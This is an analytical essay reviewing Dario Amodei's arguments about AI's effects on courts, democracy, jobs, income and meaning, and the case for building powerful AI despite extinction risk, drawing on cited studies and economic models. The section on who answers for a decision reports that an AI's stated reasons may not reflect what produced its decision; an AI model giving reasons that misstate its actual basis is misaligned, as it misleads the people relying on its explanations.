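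People who can get past censorship may not seek out censored news. In an experiment published in 2019, Yuyu Chen and David Yang gave students in Beijing free access to the uncensored internet. Nearly half never used it, and those who did mostly ignored foreign news. When the researchers temporarily rewarded some students for reading such news, many kept reading afterwards and changed their opinions. An AI adviser might arouse the same interest through conversation, so the result partly supports Amodei's plan. But the plan also requires giving AI to the citizens of hostile governments while keeping it from those governments, whose police could use it to predict the protests it helps dissidents organise.

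### Fairer courts

A camera can enforce a speed limit, but ordinary software cannot apply a legal standard such as a ban on "cruel and unusual punishment", which judges must interpret and may interpret differently. Amodei calls AI the first technology that can make "broad, fuzzy judgements in a repeatable and mechanical way". It would weigh the messy facts of a case as a person does, but would treat the same case the same way every time. He suggests that AI would advise judges rather than replace them, and that it might also monitor courts and police for violations of basic rights.

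Reasonableness is the standard courts use most often. In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) put 25 questions about it to 26 AI models and compared the answers with those of 500 survey respondents.

| What is a reasonable... | People's median answer | Models' median answer |
|---|---|---|
| time to detain an immigrant before removal? | 10 days | 90 days |
| wait before a criminal trial? | 6 weeks | 12 weeks |
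| length for a police traffic stop? | 12 minutes | 15 minutes |
| period to bar an ex-employee from working for competitors? | 6 months | 12 months |
| share of profits for a car maker to spend on extra safety features? | 15% | 5% |

On most questions, the models' answers fell within the range of the people's answers and varied much less. But the models tended to favour the government and perhaps companies, and their answers were slightly closer to those of people who were white, male, older or better educated. The largest gap may have arisen because the models recalled the 90-day period that American immigration law sets for carrying out removals, when the question called for a judgement. Still, if every court used the same model, its bias would affect every case, whereas other judges may not share one judge's bias.

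In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that other researchers had given to 31 American federal judges. Versions of the case varied in whether the defendant seemed sympathetic and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Sympathy influenced the judges, but GPT-4o followed precedent and ignored sympathy, much as law students had done. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, a summary that Claude wrote and Posner and Saran (2025) lightly edited, reports that telling GPT-4o to consider sympathy made no difference because it treated sympathy as legally irrelevant.

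Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, compared about 50,000 decisions by people and three models, including GPT-4o, and found the same rigidity in the models. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law and ignored the law when told to do justice, while people balanced the two. Some prompts made the models a little less rigid, so later models may well be more flexible.

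Anyone who shares Amodei's concern about favouritism could welcome these results, since a court that is gentler with likeable defendants does not treat people equally. Posner and Saran reply that experienced judges depart from rules to avoid unjust outcomes. Thomson Reuters answers Amodei with *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 case in which the Supreme Court ruled against racial segregation in schools. A perfectly consistent judge would have upheld segregation, because precedent had allowed it since 1896. This is a strong argument against letting AI decide what the law should become. It is weaker in routine cases, where a defendant gains little from a judge's freedom to be inconsistent.

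Even consistency depends on which model a court uses. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes an experiment in which five AI systems advised on whether to break a contract when a better deal came along and the other side could receive full compensation. GPT-5 advised breaking it every time, while Claude Opus 4.1 did so only 3.9% of the time. In the tests reported in *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), however, people disagreed with one another far more than models did. Models may agree on many legal questions and still split completely on some. Courts would have to choose a model, and replacing it with a newer version could change the outcome of cases even if the law stayed the same.

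One clear advantage of AI over judges is that researchers can test it thoroughly. They can run the same case a thousand times and change only the defendant's race, and Amodei hopes they will also be able to look inside a model for hidden biases. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) reports mixed results for five models. They were less prone than people to the halo effect, in which one good quality influences the whole judgement, but more prone to see victims as morally better because they had suffered.

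The best evidence from working courts comes from Pakistan, which has fewer than two judges per 100,000 people, compared with 22 in the European Union. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges to three groups. The first received an AI assistant called JudgeGPT and training in its use, the second received JudgeGPT and a general technology course, and the third received only the general course. Judges trained to use JudgeGPT used it about four times as much as those who had it but took the general course. In a district with a typical share of judges trained to use JudgeGPT, courts resolved about 1,848 more cases a year, a rise of 6.3%.

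Appeals fell slightly, so the extra speed did not obviously lower the quality of decisions. The researchers found little change in religious or gender bias in the judges' writing. JudgeGPT sped up justice, which matters a great deal to people waiting for a hearing, but the trial offers little support for the hope that AI will make judges more impartial.

### What risk scores taught

Courts have used simpler algorithms for years. COMPAS, a commercial program, scores American defendants on how likely they are to commit another crime. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined its scores in a Florida county. Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS had labelled 45% of black defendants as higher risk, but only 23% of white defendants. The company replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups, which was also largely correct.

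The two kinds of fairness conflict whenever groups reoffend at different rates. Let *p* be the share of a group that reoffends, *t* the share of reoffenders whom the program labels high risk, and *v* the share of people with that label who do reoffend. The program correctly labels *pt* of the group and wrongly labels *pt*(1 − *v*)/*v*. Dividing the second number by the share who do not reoffend gives

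share of non-reoffenders labelled high risk = *pt*(1 − *v*) / [*v*(1 − *p*)]

If *t* and *v* are both 60%, this comes to 40% for a group in which half reoffend and 27% for one in which 40% do. To equalise these error rates, the program would have to give the label different meanings for different groups, or find a different share of each group's reoffenders. More intelligence could reduce both kinds of error, but as long as prediction is imperfect, somebody must decide which kind of fairness matters more. An AI that seemed neutral would still reflect such a choice, and Coan and Surden (2025) warn that judges could easily overlook it.

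Human judges, however, set a low standard for comparison. *Man and machine* (2026), a review, finds that people's predictions are sometimes as good as those of algorithms and sometimes worse. It cites an estimate that at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes in predicting defendants' misconduct. It also describes a study in which a model trained only to imitate judges' past decisions did better at reducing crime than the judges did, probably because it copied their general policy without their lapses. This is some of the best evidence for Amodei's view that repeatable judgement is valuable in itself.

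### Who answers for a decision

University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* describes an April 2026 lecture in which Eric Posner gave three reasons for keeping human judges. First, the reasons an AI gives may not be what led to its decision. Second, courts belong to a complex system of institutions that would be hard to copy. Third, AI learns law from published opinions, which often leave out why judges ruled as they did. In a close case, Posner wants "a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it".

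The first problem weakens an obvious safeguard, having people read the AI's reasoning. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) compared a model's predictions with rulings of the European Court of Human Rights and found that the quality of the model's reasoning gave essentially no indication of whether its prediction matched the court's decision. Afrouzi, in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, goes further and argues that even a perfect prediction of a good judge's ruling would not supply a valid reason for that ruling. A defendant is owed reasons, and a correlation between legal texts is not a reason. But human judges' stated reasons may not be their real ones either, as Posner's third point implies.

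Amodei's proposal mostly avoids these objections, because a judge would still make and sign the decision. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) suggests using AI to check a ruling against past cases, or against principles that the public has agreed on. A judge who disagreed with the AI could then explain why. *Generative Gap Filling* adds that courts can measure a model's uncertainty and so decide when to distrust it. But busy judges may stop disagreeing. In February 2026 a federal appeals court commented on a judge who had told a newspaper about using AI in some of his work, and repeated a senator's warning that AI "must not be a substitute for legal judgment" (The Volokh Conspiracy, *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI*, 2026).

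### Finding common ground

Amodei also hopes that AI can help citizens settle their differences. The main experiment on this used Google DeepMind's "Habermas Machine", named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. People write their opinions on a question such as whether to lower the voting age. One language model drafts several statements for the group, and a second predicts how strongly each member would endorse each statement. The members criticise the winning draft, and the system revises it.

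*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports a sample of 5,734 British residents. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), people preferred the AI's statements to a human mediator's a little over 56% of the time, and the AI's statements took account of dissenting views as well as the majority's. The lead is modest, and the human mediators were ordinary participants, so the result does not show that AI is better than a professional mediator. AI's larger advantage is scale, since it can summarise thousands of opinions at little cost. But people must still find time to read, write and come back, as *Habermolt* (2026) points out.

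Agreement on a statement may also be shallow. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) defines common ground as what people accept for the purposes of a conversation, without necessarily believing it deeply. The machine also doesn't give participants any facts, as *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) notes, so a misinformed group could agree on something false. Some people may not want to take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* describes a survey of 1,850 Germans in which respondents were less willing to join a discussion if AI helped to run it.

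Anthropic tried a related method on its own model in 2023. With the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, it asked about 1,000 Americans which principles an AI should follow. The participants used Polis, software from the Computational Democracy Project that groups people by how they vote on one another's statements. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Anthropic turned the widely supported statements into a "constitution", a list of principles for training the model. About half of its ideas overlapped with the company's own list. A model trained on the public's version was about as capable as one trained on Anthropic's and showed less social bias.

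The exercise showed that a company can build a working model from public opinion. But the exercise reached consensus partly by leaving out statements that divided people, such as one that AI should put the needs of marginalised communities first, while a parliament often has to decide such questions.

### Public services

Amodei would like everyone to have an AI that gets them whatever the government legally owes them and explains the government's rules. For example, about one in five American workers who qualify for the earned income tax credit, a payment to people on low wages, do not claim it. An AI that identified these workers as eligible and filled in the form could help them without any change in the law.

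Early services have made serious mistakes. New York City launched a chatbot for business owners in 2023, and reporters at The Markup found the next year that the chatbot was telling employers they could take workers' tips, which is illegal. Developers could probably prevent many such errors by making chatbots consult official pages, since the correct answers already exist.

Using AI to decide who receives a benefit is riskier than using it to explain how to apply. Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan used a much simpler automated system to detect fraud in unemployment claims. The state later reviewed about 22,000 of the system's fraud findings and judged 93% of them wrong. By then, people had lost wages and tax refunds.

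### Proposals to protect civil liberties

In June 2026 Amodei proposed that anyone facing legal or regulatory action by the government have access to AI at least as capable as the government's. He suggested adding this right to American administrative law, or treating it as part of due process or the right to a lawyer. Without it, an agency could use AI to find every technical violation in a small company's records while the owner looked for a lawyer.

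Equally good models would not make the two sides equal if the agency could run a thousand copies and the owner only one, so the right would have to cover computing power too. Good advice could also remain a product for professionals. OpenAI's *Introducing Astra for Law* (2026) presents a version of its most powerful model for law firms and legal technology companies. People would still need some protection from errors, since Vals AI's *LegalBench Leaderboard and Methodology* gives the best model a score of just under 89% on a set of legal reasoning tasks in October 2026.

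Amodei would also ban the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons, including by police. A fleet of drones might carry out an unlawful order that soldiers could refuse, so a leader who controlled it would need far fewer willing people to seize power. He accepts such weapons for defence against foreign enemies, provided that courts or a legal review panel can switch them off or that developers train them to respond to legitimate authority. Under the second option, a weapon would have to determine which side was legitimate in a crisis where both claimed authority. A ban is simpler to enforce, unless the officials responsible for enforcing it want to break it.

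His third proposal is for Congress to close a gap in the protection of personal data. American police generally need a warrant to make a phone company hand over someone's location history, but agencies can buy similar data from brokers. Until recently, nobody had time to read most of it, but AI could combine location, purchases and messages to infer the private lives of millions of people. The House of Representatives passed a bill against agencies' data purchases in 2024, but the Senate did not. Amodei also wants checks on AI companies as well as on governments.

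### When governments no longer need their citizens

All these protections depend on governments having reasons to respect them. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that modern states serve their citizens partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. In the United States, taxes on individual incomes and payrolls raise more than four-fifths of federal revenue. If AI did most of the work, a government could tax the owners of datacenters instead and use machines as police and soldiers. Strikes and mass refusals to cooperate, which have helped to bring down many dictators, would become much less effective.

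Countries that depend on oil revenue offer a partial test of whether democracy can survive if citizens lose their economic power. Many are autocracies whose rulers can pay for security forces without taxing the public. Norway is also rich in oil but remains a democracy, and it had strong democratic institutions before it found oil. This suggests that existing democracies could survive such a loss, but that new ones would find it harder to emerge. The loss would therefore threaten Amodei's hope of spreading democracy more than his hope of improving it where it exists.

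In January 2026 Amodei doubted whether social and political systems were mature enough for the power that AI would bring. His best reply to this objection is to put safeguards into law early. Citizens can still vote and strike, and they could use that leverage, before it weakens, to win a right to AI advice or a ban on domestic drone forces. If powerful AI is one or two years away, as he estimates, legislatures have very little time to act.

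## Work, income and meaning

In the last part of his essay, Amodei asks how people will make a living and find meaning if AI can do everything better than they can. He finds the economic question harder. He is fairly confident that people could live meaningful lives, but he expects AI to become so capable and cheap in the long run that "our current economic setup will no longer make sense". He doesn't claim to know what should replace it. He argues that societies usually work out such questions gradually, and that hunter-gatherers could not have imagined how people who never hunt would feed themselves or find a purpose.

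### Why people might keep their jobs at first

In 2024 Amodei argued that as long as AI did only 90% of a job, the other 10% would keep almost everyone employed. If an accountant spends ten hours on each set of accounts and AI takes over nine of those hours, the accountant can finish ten sets in the time one used to take. Every accountant keeps a job if lower prices lead customers to order ten times as many sets, but if they order only four times as many, the profession needs only four in every ten accountants.

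The optimistic case is often called the Jevons paradox, after the nineteenth-century economist William Stanley Jevons, who noticed that more efficient steam engines increased Britain's total use of coal. In farming, however, better machines eventually reduced the number of farmers, because people can eat only so much. Amodei says that 90% of Americans lived on farms 250 years ago and that the share is now in the low single digits. Farm workers were able to move to factories and later to offices because machines could not yet do those jobs.

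### Comparative advantage and its limit

People could still find work even if AI were better at every task. Suppose a company needs to translate documents and settle customers' complaints.

| One hour of work by | Pages translated | Or complaints settled |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 1,000 | 20 |
| A person | 2 | 2 |

The AI is 500 times as good as the person at translating but only ten times as good at settling complaints. Settling a complaint takes the AI as long as translating 50 pages, but takes the person only as long as translating one. The person should therefore settle complaints. By settling two an hour, the person saves six minutes of computing, in which the AI can translate another 100 pages. If the person translated instead, the company would gain only two pages an hour. This is comparative advantage, and it depends on computing being scarce enough that saving six minutes matters.

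The same example shows how low pay could fall. The company won't pay more for an hour of the person's work than for six minutes of computing. That limit is $20 if computing costs $200 an hour, and $2 if the price drops to $20. If instructing the person and checking the results takes seven minutes of computing, more than the six it would save, the company has no reason to hire anyone. Amodei made this point in January 2026, when he wrote that even tiny transaction costs could rule out trade with AI thousands of times more productive than people.

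Cheaper computing would make many goods and services cheaper, so $2 might buy more than it does now. But housing and food may not get cheaper, because they need land and energy that datacenters also need. The useful work that comparative advantage can guarantee people might therefore not pay enough to live on.

### Restrepo's model

Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale and a member of Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, works out in *We Won't be Missed* (2025) what would happen to pay if computers could do all valuable work and computing power kept growing. He divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy or food, must expand for the economy to keep growing. Supplementary work, such as hospitality or live performance, is valuable, but the economy can grow without more of it.

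In the model, computers eventually do all the bottleneck work, though people may do some of it alongside them. An essential task that only people did would become a weak link and hold growth back. People may keep some supplementary work to themselves, but their pay still can't exceed the cost of automating it. In the long run,

highest possible wage = value of one unit of computing × units needed to do the same work

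As the economy adds more computers, wages stop rising while output keeps growing. Suppose computers and people each produce 50 units of output. If computing power grows a hundredfold, computers produce 5,000 units and people still produce 50. The workers are no poorer, but their share of income has fallen from 50% to about 1%. Most of the rest goes to whoever owns the computers.

Restrepo also finds that workers as a group would earn at least as much as they did before AI. If they didn't, they could set up a separate economy without AI and produce what they used to. He acknowledges that this argument can fail if the separate economy has to compete with AI for land or other scarce resources. The argument also concerns total wages, so some workers could lose a great deal.

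How smoothly wages adjust depends on what limits automation. If computers are scarce, automation spreads gradually and workers have time to move to other work. If the limit is what AI can do, pay can fall suddenly, because a worker may earn a high wage for their last task that AI can't do until a new model can do it.

In *Discussion*, a comment on Restrepo's work, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) doubt that workers would gain from full automation. They object that Restrepo compares full automation with none, whereas today's economy is already partly automated. Automating the rest could lower wages, they argue, especially if AI takes over the most expert parts of people's jobs. They also doubt that computers can replace people where being human is the point, as in sport.

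They add that the transition could be slow. Microprocessor performance improved by 52% a year in 1994–2003 but by only 4% a year in 2015–2018. They cite a study of computer vision which estimated that people would remain cheaper for many tasks for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year. But they also report that between 2014 and 2023 better algorithms improved language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in computing would have, so AI could still progress quickly even if chips improve slowly.

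Restrepo's figures suggest that his end state is some way off. He puts the world's computing capacity at about 10²¹ calculations a second and a human brain's at 10¹⁶ or more. At 10¹⁶ each, eight billion brains have about 80,000 times the capacity of the world's computers. This comparison is rough, because AI may need far less computing than a brain does for the same task. But by Amodei's definition, even a million copies of powerful AI would do the thinking of 10 to 100 million people, in a world with about 3.6 billion workers. That supports Amodei's guess that the human economy could last a little beyond the arrival of powerful AI.

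### Amodei's warnings about jobs

In his 2024 essay, Amodei expected serious trouble for workers only in the long run. By May 2025, he thought it could come soon. He said AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025).

In January 2026 Amodei gave four reasons for thinking that workers would probably not adjust as they had in the past. AI is improving faster than earlier technologies did. It affects many professions at once, so a graduate who can't find work in finance may be unable to switch to consulting or law, and AI may be able to do any new jobs that appear. It tends to match weaker workers before stronger ones, which could leave people with lower intellectual ability in a permanent "underclass". Finally, developers look for tasks that a model does badly and train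 the next model to do them.

The last reason undermines his 2024 argument, because the 10% of a job left to people would keep shrinking. He also doubts that people could rely on physical work instead, since AI could speed up robot development.

In May 2026 Amodei returned to the 90% argument at an event with Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase. In *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, Lichtenberg (2026) calls this a change of narrative and suggests that sounding optimistic may have become politically useful. But Amodei warned at the same event that AI's speed could cause "big disruption", and a month later he called lasting job losses "a decent possibility". He seems to have held both views throughout, and to see the 90% argument as describing a stage that he now expects to be short.

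### Evidence from employment

The best-known evidence of harm comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen. They used records of millions of workers from ADP, the largest American payroll company. After late 2022, employment among people aged 22 to 25 fell by 13% in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to the least exposed. Older workers in the same occupations did not see this fall. The comparison accounts for anything that affected a whole company equally, such as falling sales. It can't fully rule out other causes that hit junior office jobs hardest, such as the end of the hiring boom that followed the pandemic.

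*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI to official records of pay and hours. Workers who used chatbots fared much the same as those who didn't, and the study ruled out average effects larger than 1%. Its data ended in 2024, however, before AI agents could do long tasks alone.

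A March 2026 study by Anthropic's economists found that companies used AI for only a fraction of the work it could do (Angelo, *Anthropic just mapped out which jobs AI could potentially replace*, 2026). The rate at which workers aged 22 to 25 found jobs in occupations exposed to AI had fallen by 14%, though this result was only marginally significant, according to the marketing agency Digital Applied (2026).

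In July Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, reported that unemployment had not risen more among workers in jobs exposed to AI than among other workers. The overall US unemployment rate was 4.2% in June. Lichtenberg treats McCrory's finding as a rebuttal of Amodei in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* (2026). McCrory does not expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably within a year. He accepts that young people in exposed occupations face a harder job market but regards this as normal adjustment, according to 中财网's *Anthropic经济主管反驳CEO* (2026).

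These findings are compatible. If young workers in the most exposed jobs make up 2% of the labour force, a 13% fall in their employment would raise overall unemployment by only about a quarter of a percentage point, even if none of them found other work. Companies can also stop hiring graduates without laying anyone off, so the harm may appear first among people who have not yet started a career.

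None of this refutes Amodei's warning, because he said the losses could take until 2030. But even 10% unemployment would mean roughly ten million more Americans out of work, and job losses on that scale had not begun by mid-2026. According to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), Anthropic's economists published three scenarios in September for the next four years, and said it could be clear within a year or two which path the economy was on. In the most extreme scenario, the economy is growing by 15.4% a year by 2030 and unemployment reaches 11.9%, near the bottom of Amodei's range. The economists did not say how likely they thought any of the scenarios was.

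### Replacing lost income

In 2024 Amodei suggested a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, as a small part of the solution. He also imagined an economy run by AI systems that would give people resources according to rules based on human values. His June 2026 proposals are more conventional. Anthropic's accompanying policy framework (Anthropic, 2026) reviews evidence for many of the measures. Anthropic's *Reviewing the evidence on worker retraining programs* combines 56 randomised American studies of training.

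| Proposal | How it would work | Evidence or difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Wage insurance | The government tops up the pay of people who lose a job and take a worse-paid one | American evidence suggests it pays for itself, but Canadian and German results are less encouraging |
| Retention incentives | Companies get tax credits for moving workers to new roles | They can save jobs but also prop up unproductive firms |
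| Training grants | The government pays for courses linked to employers | On average, training raises employment by 2 to 3 percentage points and earnings by about $1,000 a year, for about $13,000 per place |
| Capital accounts | Everyone owns investments, perhaps including shares in AI companies | They grow too slowly to help people who lose jobs soon |
| Long-term income support | Taxes on companies or capital gains pay for a basic income | The cost is very high unless the economy grows quickly |

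The first three measures help people move between jobs, so they would do little if AI could do the new jobs too. Capital accounts would fit Restrepo's model better, because they give people a share of the income that goes to the owners of computers. But the accounts would need time to grow. At a return of 7% a year, $1,000 grows to only about $1,400 in five years, though it reaches almost $3,900 in twenty.

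A basic income could start immediately. Paying every American adult $12,000 a year would cost about $3.2 trillion, or roughly a tenth of GDP. If the economy grew by 10% a year for five years, the same payment would take only about 6.5% of GDP. This is why Amodei expects fast growth to create the tax base for supporting people. But governments would have to tax the few people and companies receiving most of the gains, who would have the money and a reason to resist.

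In its framework, Anthropic also considers slowing automation. If unemployment reached about 10% and the economy could not adapt, the company would support government rules on how fast firms replace workers. The rules would have to apply to every firm, since one that slowed down alone would lose business to the others.

### Meaning without paid work

By June 2026 Amodei regarded meaning as "ultimately more important" than income. He was "very optimistic" that people could live lives of deep purpose, but thought society would have to work out how, because policy could not do it directly. Anthropic's framework calls financial support the more tractable of the two problems, whereas Amodei's 2024 essay had treated meaning as the easier one. In that essay he argues that a task doesn't become meaningless just because AI could do it better, since most people aren't the best in the world at anything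 and it doesn't seem to bother them much. He enjoys swimming and video games, although they produce nothing of economic value. He thinks meaning comes mostly from relationships, and that people who want to achieve something could still spend years on a difficult project. People still devote their lives to chess, for example, although computers have long been better at it.

Research on unemployment gives some reason for doubt. After a factory closed in the Austrian village of Marienthal around 1930, the sociologist Marie Jahoda and her colleagues found that villagers borrowed about half as many library books as before, though they had far more time to read. Poverty may have caused much of this apathy. To separate the effects of work and income, Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues randomly assigned 745 Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh to paid work, a similar amount of cash without work, or neither.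 They reported in 2022 that work improved mental well-being much more than cash did, and that about two-thirds of the workers would have continued for a time without pay. A refugee camp offers few other ways to spend the day, so the benefit might be smaller where people have more choice.

A German study suggests that the harm of unemployment also depends on what society expects. In 2014 Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb reported that long-term unemployed people became more satisfied with their lives when they officially retired, even though they still had no job. Society doesn't expect retired people to work. Being without a job might hurt much less if hardly anyone worked, but if 15% of people had no work while most of their neighbours still did, they would probably feel the full stigma. Amodei's view of meaning may therefore be more accurate for the distant future than for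 the transition.

Betsey Stevenson, an economist at the University of Michigan, agrees with Amodei that work is not the main source of meaning. According to the university's Ford School, she says that most American workers find meaning in their connections with others in their community rather than in their jobs. She points out that people in richer countries report less sense of purpose. This is weak evidence about the effects of losing a job, because people in poor countries work too, and many are more religious. Stevenson doesn't think the problem will solve itself. Her essay emphasises trust and social cohesion as well as income, according to Project Liberty Institute's *Stanford Digital Economy Lab Releases "The Digitalist Papers, Volume 2"* (2025). If jobs are where many people meet, losing them could weaken the relationships that Amodei and Stevenson expect to provide meaning.

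The philosopher John Danaher welcomes the end of paid work. In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), he argues that most jobs are bad for people and getting worse. He worries more that machines will take over solving important problems, which would leave people with less to achieve. His preferred answer, a life of games, crafts and other pursuits that people value for their own sake, is close to Amodei's.

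Nick Bostrom, in *Deep Utopia* (2024), doubts that leisure would keep its purpose either. Someone who cycles up a mountain to get fit might be able to take a drug instead, and a machine might teach a child better than a parent could. The control over body and mind that Amodei forecasts would make such choices more common. But Bostrom argues that people can adopt goals that require their own effort, such as climbing the mountain without help. Other people can also give them reasons to act, since a friend who invites someone to a wedding doesn't want a robot to come instead.

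Amodei's other examples of difficult projects, research and founding companies, are harder to preserve because people often do them to produce something others need. If AI could find a cure in a week, a scientist who spent ten years looking for it might still find the work absorbing, but patients would not need it.

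## How the expected benefits are used to justify building powerful AI

Amodei believes that powerful AI could cure most diseases, and also that it could escape human control or help somebody kill millions of people. Anyone who believes both has to explain why companies should build it. Across his essays and interviews, his answer has four steps:

1. The benefits are enormous, and people die while they wait for them.
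2. Somebody will build the technology anyway, because it is so valuable to companies and governments.
3. The size of the risk is not fixed. It depends on how developers build AI and how governments oversee it.
4. Careful developers should therefore help to build it, and stay near the front of the field, where they have the most influence.

In 2024 Amodei used the second and third steps to explain why he usually talks about risks. He argued that market forces will deliver the technology and many of its benefits whatever he says, but that people can still change the risks. He also said that AI companies that dwell on benefits sound like propagandists, and that spending too long "talking your book", or promoting what one has a stake in, is bad for the soul. He dislikes AI leaders who speak like prophets leading their people to salvation, and he thinks talk of radical futures often has a science-fiction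 tone that stops people taking it seriously. He wrote the essay anyway because he thinks people need hope as well as fear.

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei called stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". He argued that if one company stopped, others would continue almost as fast, and if every democracy stopped, autocracies would carry on. To get around this, he proposed denying advanced chips to autocracies, which would give democracies a lead they could use to work on safety.

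The first step is personal for Amodei. In July 2025 he told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz that he gets angry when people call him a doomer who wants to slow things down. His father died in 2006 of a disease that was then fatal in about 50% of cases, and a few years later doctors could cure about 95%. Amodei mentioned his father's death again in September 2026, along with his own recovery from an early cancer that nobody could have treated fifty years ago.

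However, he did so in an essay that called for a slowdown. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because studying the models available then to learn about dangerous AI was like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Researchers can learn much more from current models, so he now believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. In November he announced a six-week training delay at Anthropic and said no incident had prompted it.

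Amodei still rejects a complete halt to AI development. He says that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that AI can be built safely. He adds that if Anthropic stopped believing AI could be built safely, "we would stop". His whole argument depends on that belief, and Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts it without arguing for it.

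### How much risk the benefits could justify

Amodei doesn't calculate how large a risk would be worth taking. Charles Jones, the economist behind the weak-link model, did so in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), which *American Economic Review: Insights* published in 2024. Suppose that adopting AI carries a one-off probability δ of killing everyone. It is worth adopting if

(1 − δ) × value of life with AI > value of life without AI

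so the highest acceptable risk is 1 − (value without AI / value with AI). If AI made life twice as valuable, people should accept any risk below 50%.

The answer depends on γ, Jones's measure of how quickly extra income loses its value. When γ is 1, every doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being, without limit, but when γ is 2 or more, well-being cannot exceed a fixed limit, however high income rises. The table gives the highest acceptable risk, assuming that, without AI, incomes would grow 2% a year and people would live 100 years on average.

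| What AI delivers | γ = 1.01 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of 10% a year | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Growth of 10% a year and lives of 200 years | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |
| Infinite income at once | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| Infinite income at once and lives of 200 years | 95% | 30% | 27% |

When γ is 2, even infinite income adds little to well-being. Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. In Jones's formula, that puts present well-being at 6 on a scale with a ceiling of 7. Going straight to the ceiling would justify a risk of 1 − 6/7, or 14%. But ordinary growth would eventually bring much of the same gain without AI, which halves the justifiable risk to 7%.

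Longer life has no such ceiling. Living to 200 instead of 100 means halving the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%. Jones also gives each future year 1% less weight than the one before, so the combined discount rate falls from 2% to 1.5% a year. That makes life a third more valuable (2/1.5), which justifies a 25% risk of extinction even without any extra income. Jones says longer lives and extinction risk are "in the same units", because both change how long people can expect to live.

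The case for accepting a large risk therefore depends mainly on Amodei's most speculative medical forecast, the doubled lifespan. If AI cured every fatal disease but did not slow ageing, American life expectancy would rise only from 79 to about 90. The same calculation then gives an acceptable risk of about 7%, leaving out any gains in income or in health before death.

In a simpler version of the model, AI raises growth to 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of extinction for each year it runs. With γ at 1, the best policy is to run it for 40 years, which multiplies incomes by 55 and has a one-in-three chance of killing everyone. If the yearly risk is 2%, the best policy is to shut it down immediately. Jones says he made these risks up, and nobody can estimate the real risk precisely enough to choose between the two policies.

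The model in *The AI Dilemma* treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people, though many would consider extinction far worse. It also leaves out the option of waiting until AI is safer. Tom Houlden added that option in an extension of the model, and after he corrected an error in his code in August 2025, a pause was the best choice in some cases.

### Bostrom on when to launch

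The philosopher Nick Bostrom spent much of his career warning that AI might cause human extinction. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he compares building AI that far exceeds human abilities to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. He counts only the interests of people alive today, who have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would live another 1,400 years on average. Launching it would lengthen the average life as long as (1 − risk of extinction) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any risk below about 97%. If it gave people only 20 extra years, the limit would be about 33%.

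These limits apply to a choice between launching now and never launching. If safety research steadily reduces the risk, waiting may be better than either. The table shows the best length of wait under the basic model in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14.3 years |
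| 10% | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The model compares the deaths that occur during a delay in launching with the fall in risk. If the initial risk is 20% and falls by a tenth each year, waiting a year lowers it by two percentage points. But in the model 2.5% of people (1/40) die in that year, and 80% of them would have survived an immediate launch. This loss is also two percentage points, so there is little reason to wait.

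The annual death rate of 2.5% is too high for a short wait. Bostrom writes that 170,000 people die every day, which is about 62 million a year, or 0.75% of the world's population. His model spreads deaths evenly over time, but most people alive today will die decades from now. With a realistic death rate, the table's eight-month wait becomes roughly ten years. At an initial risk of 5% and the same rate of progress, launching at once would still be the best choice under the model.

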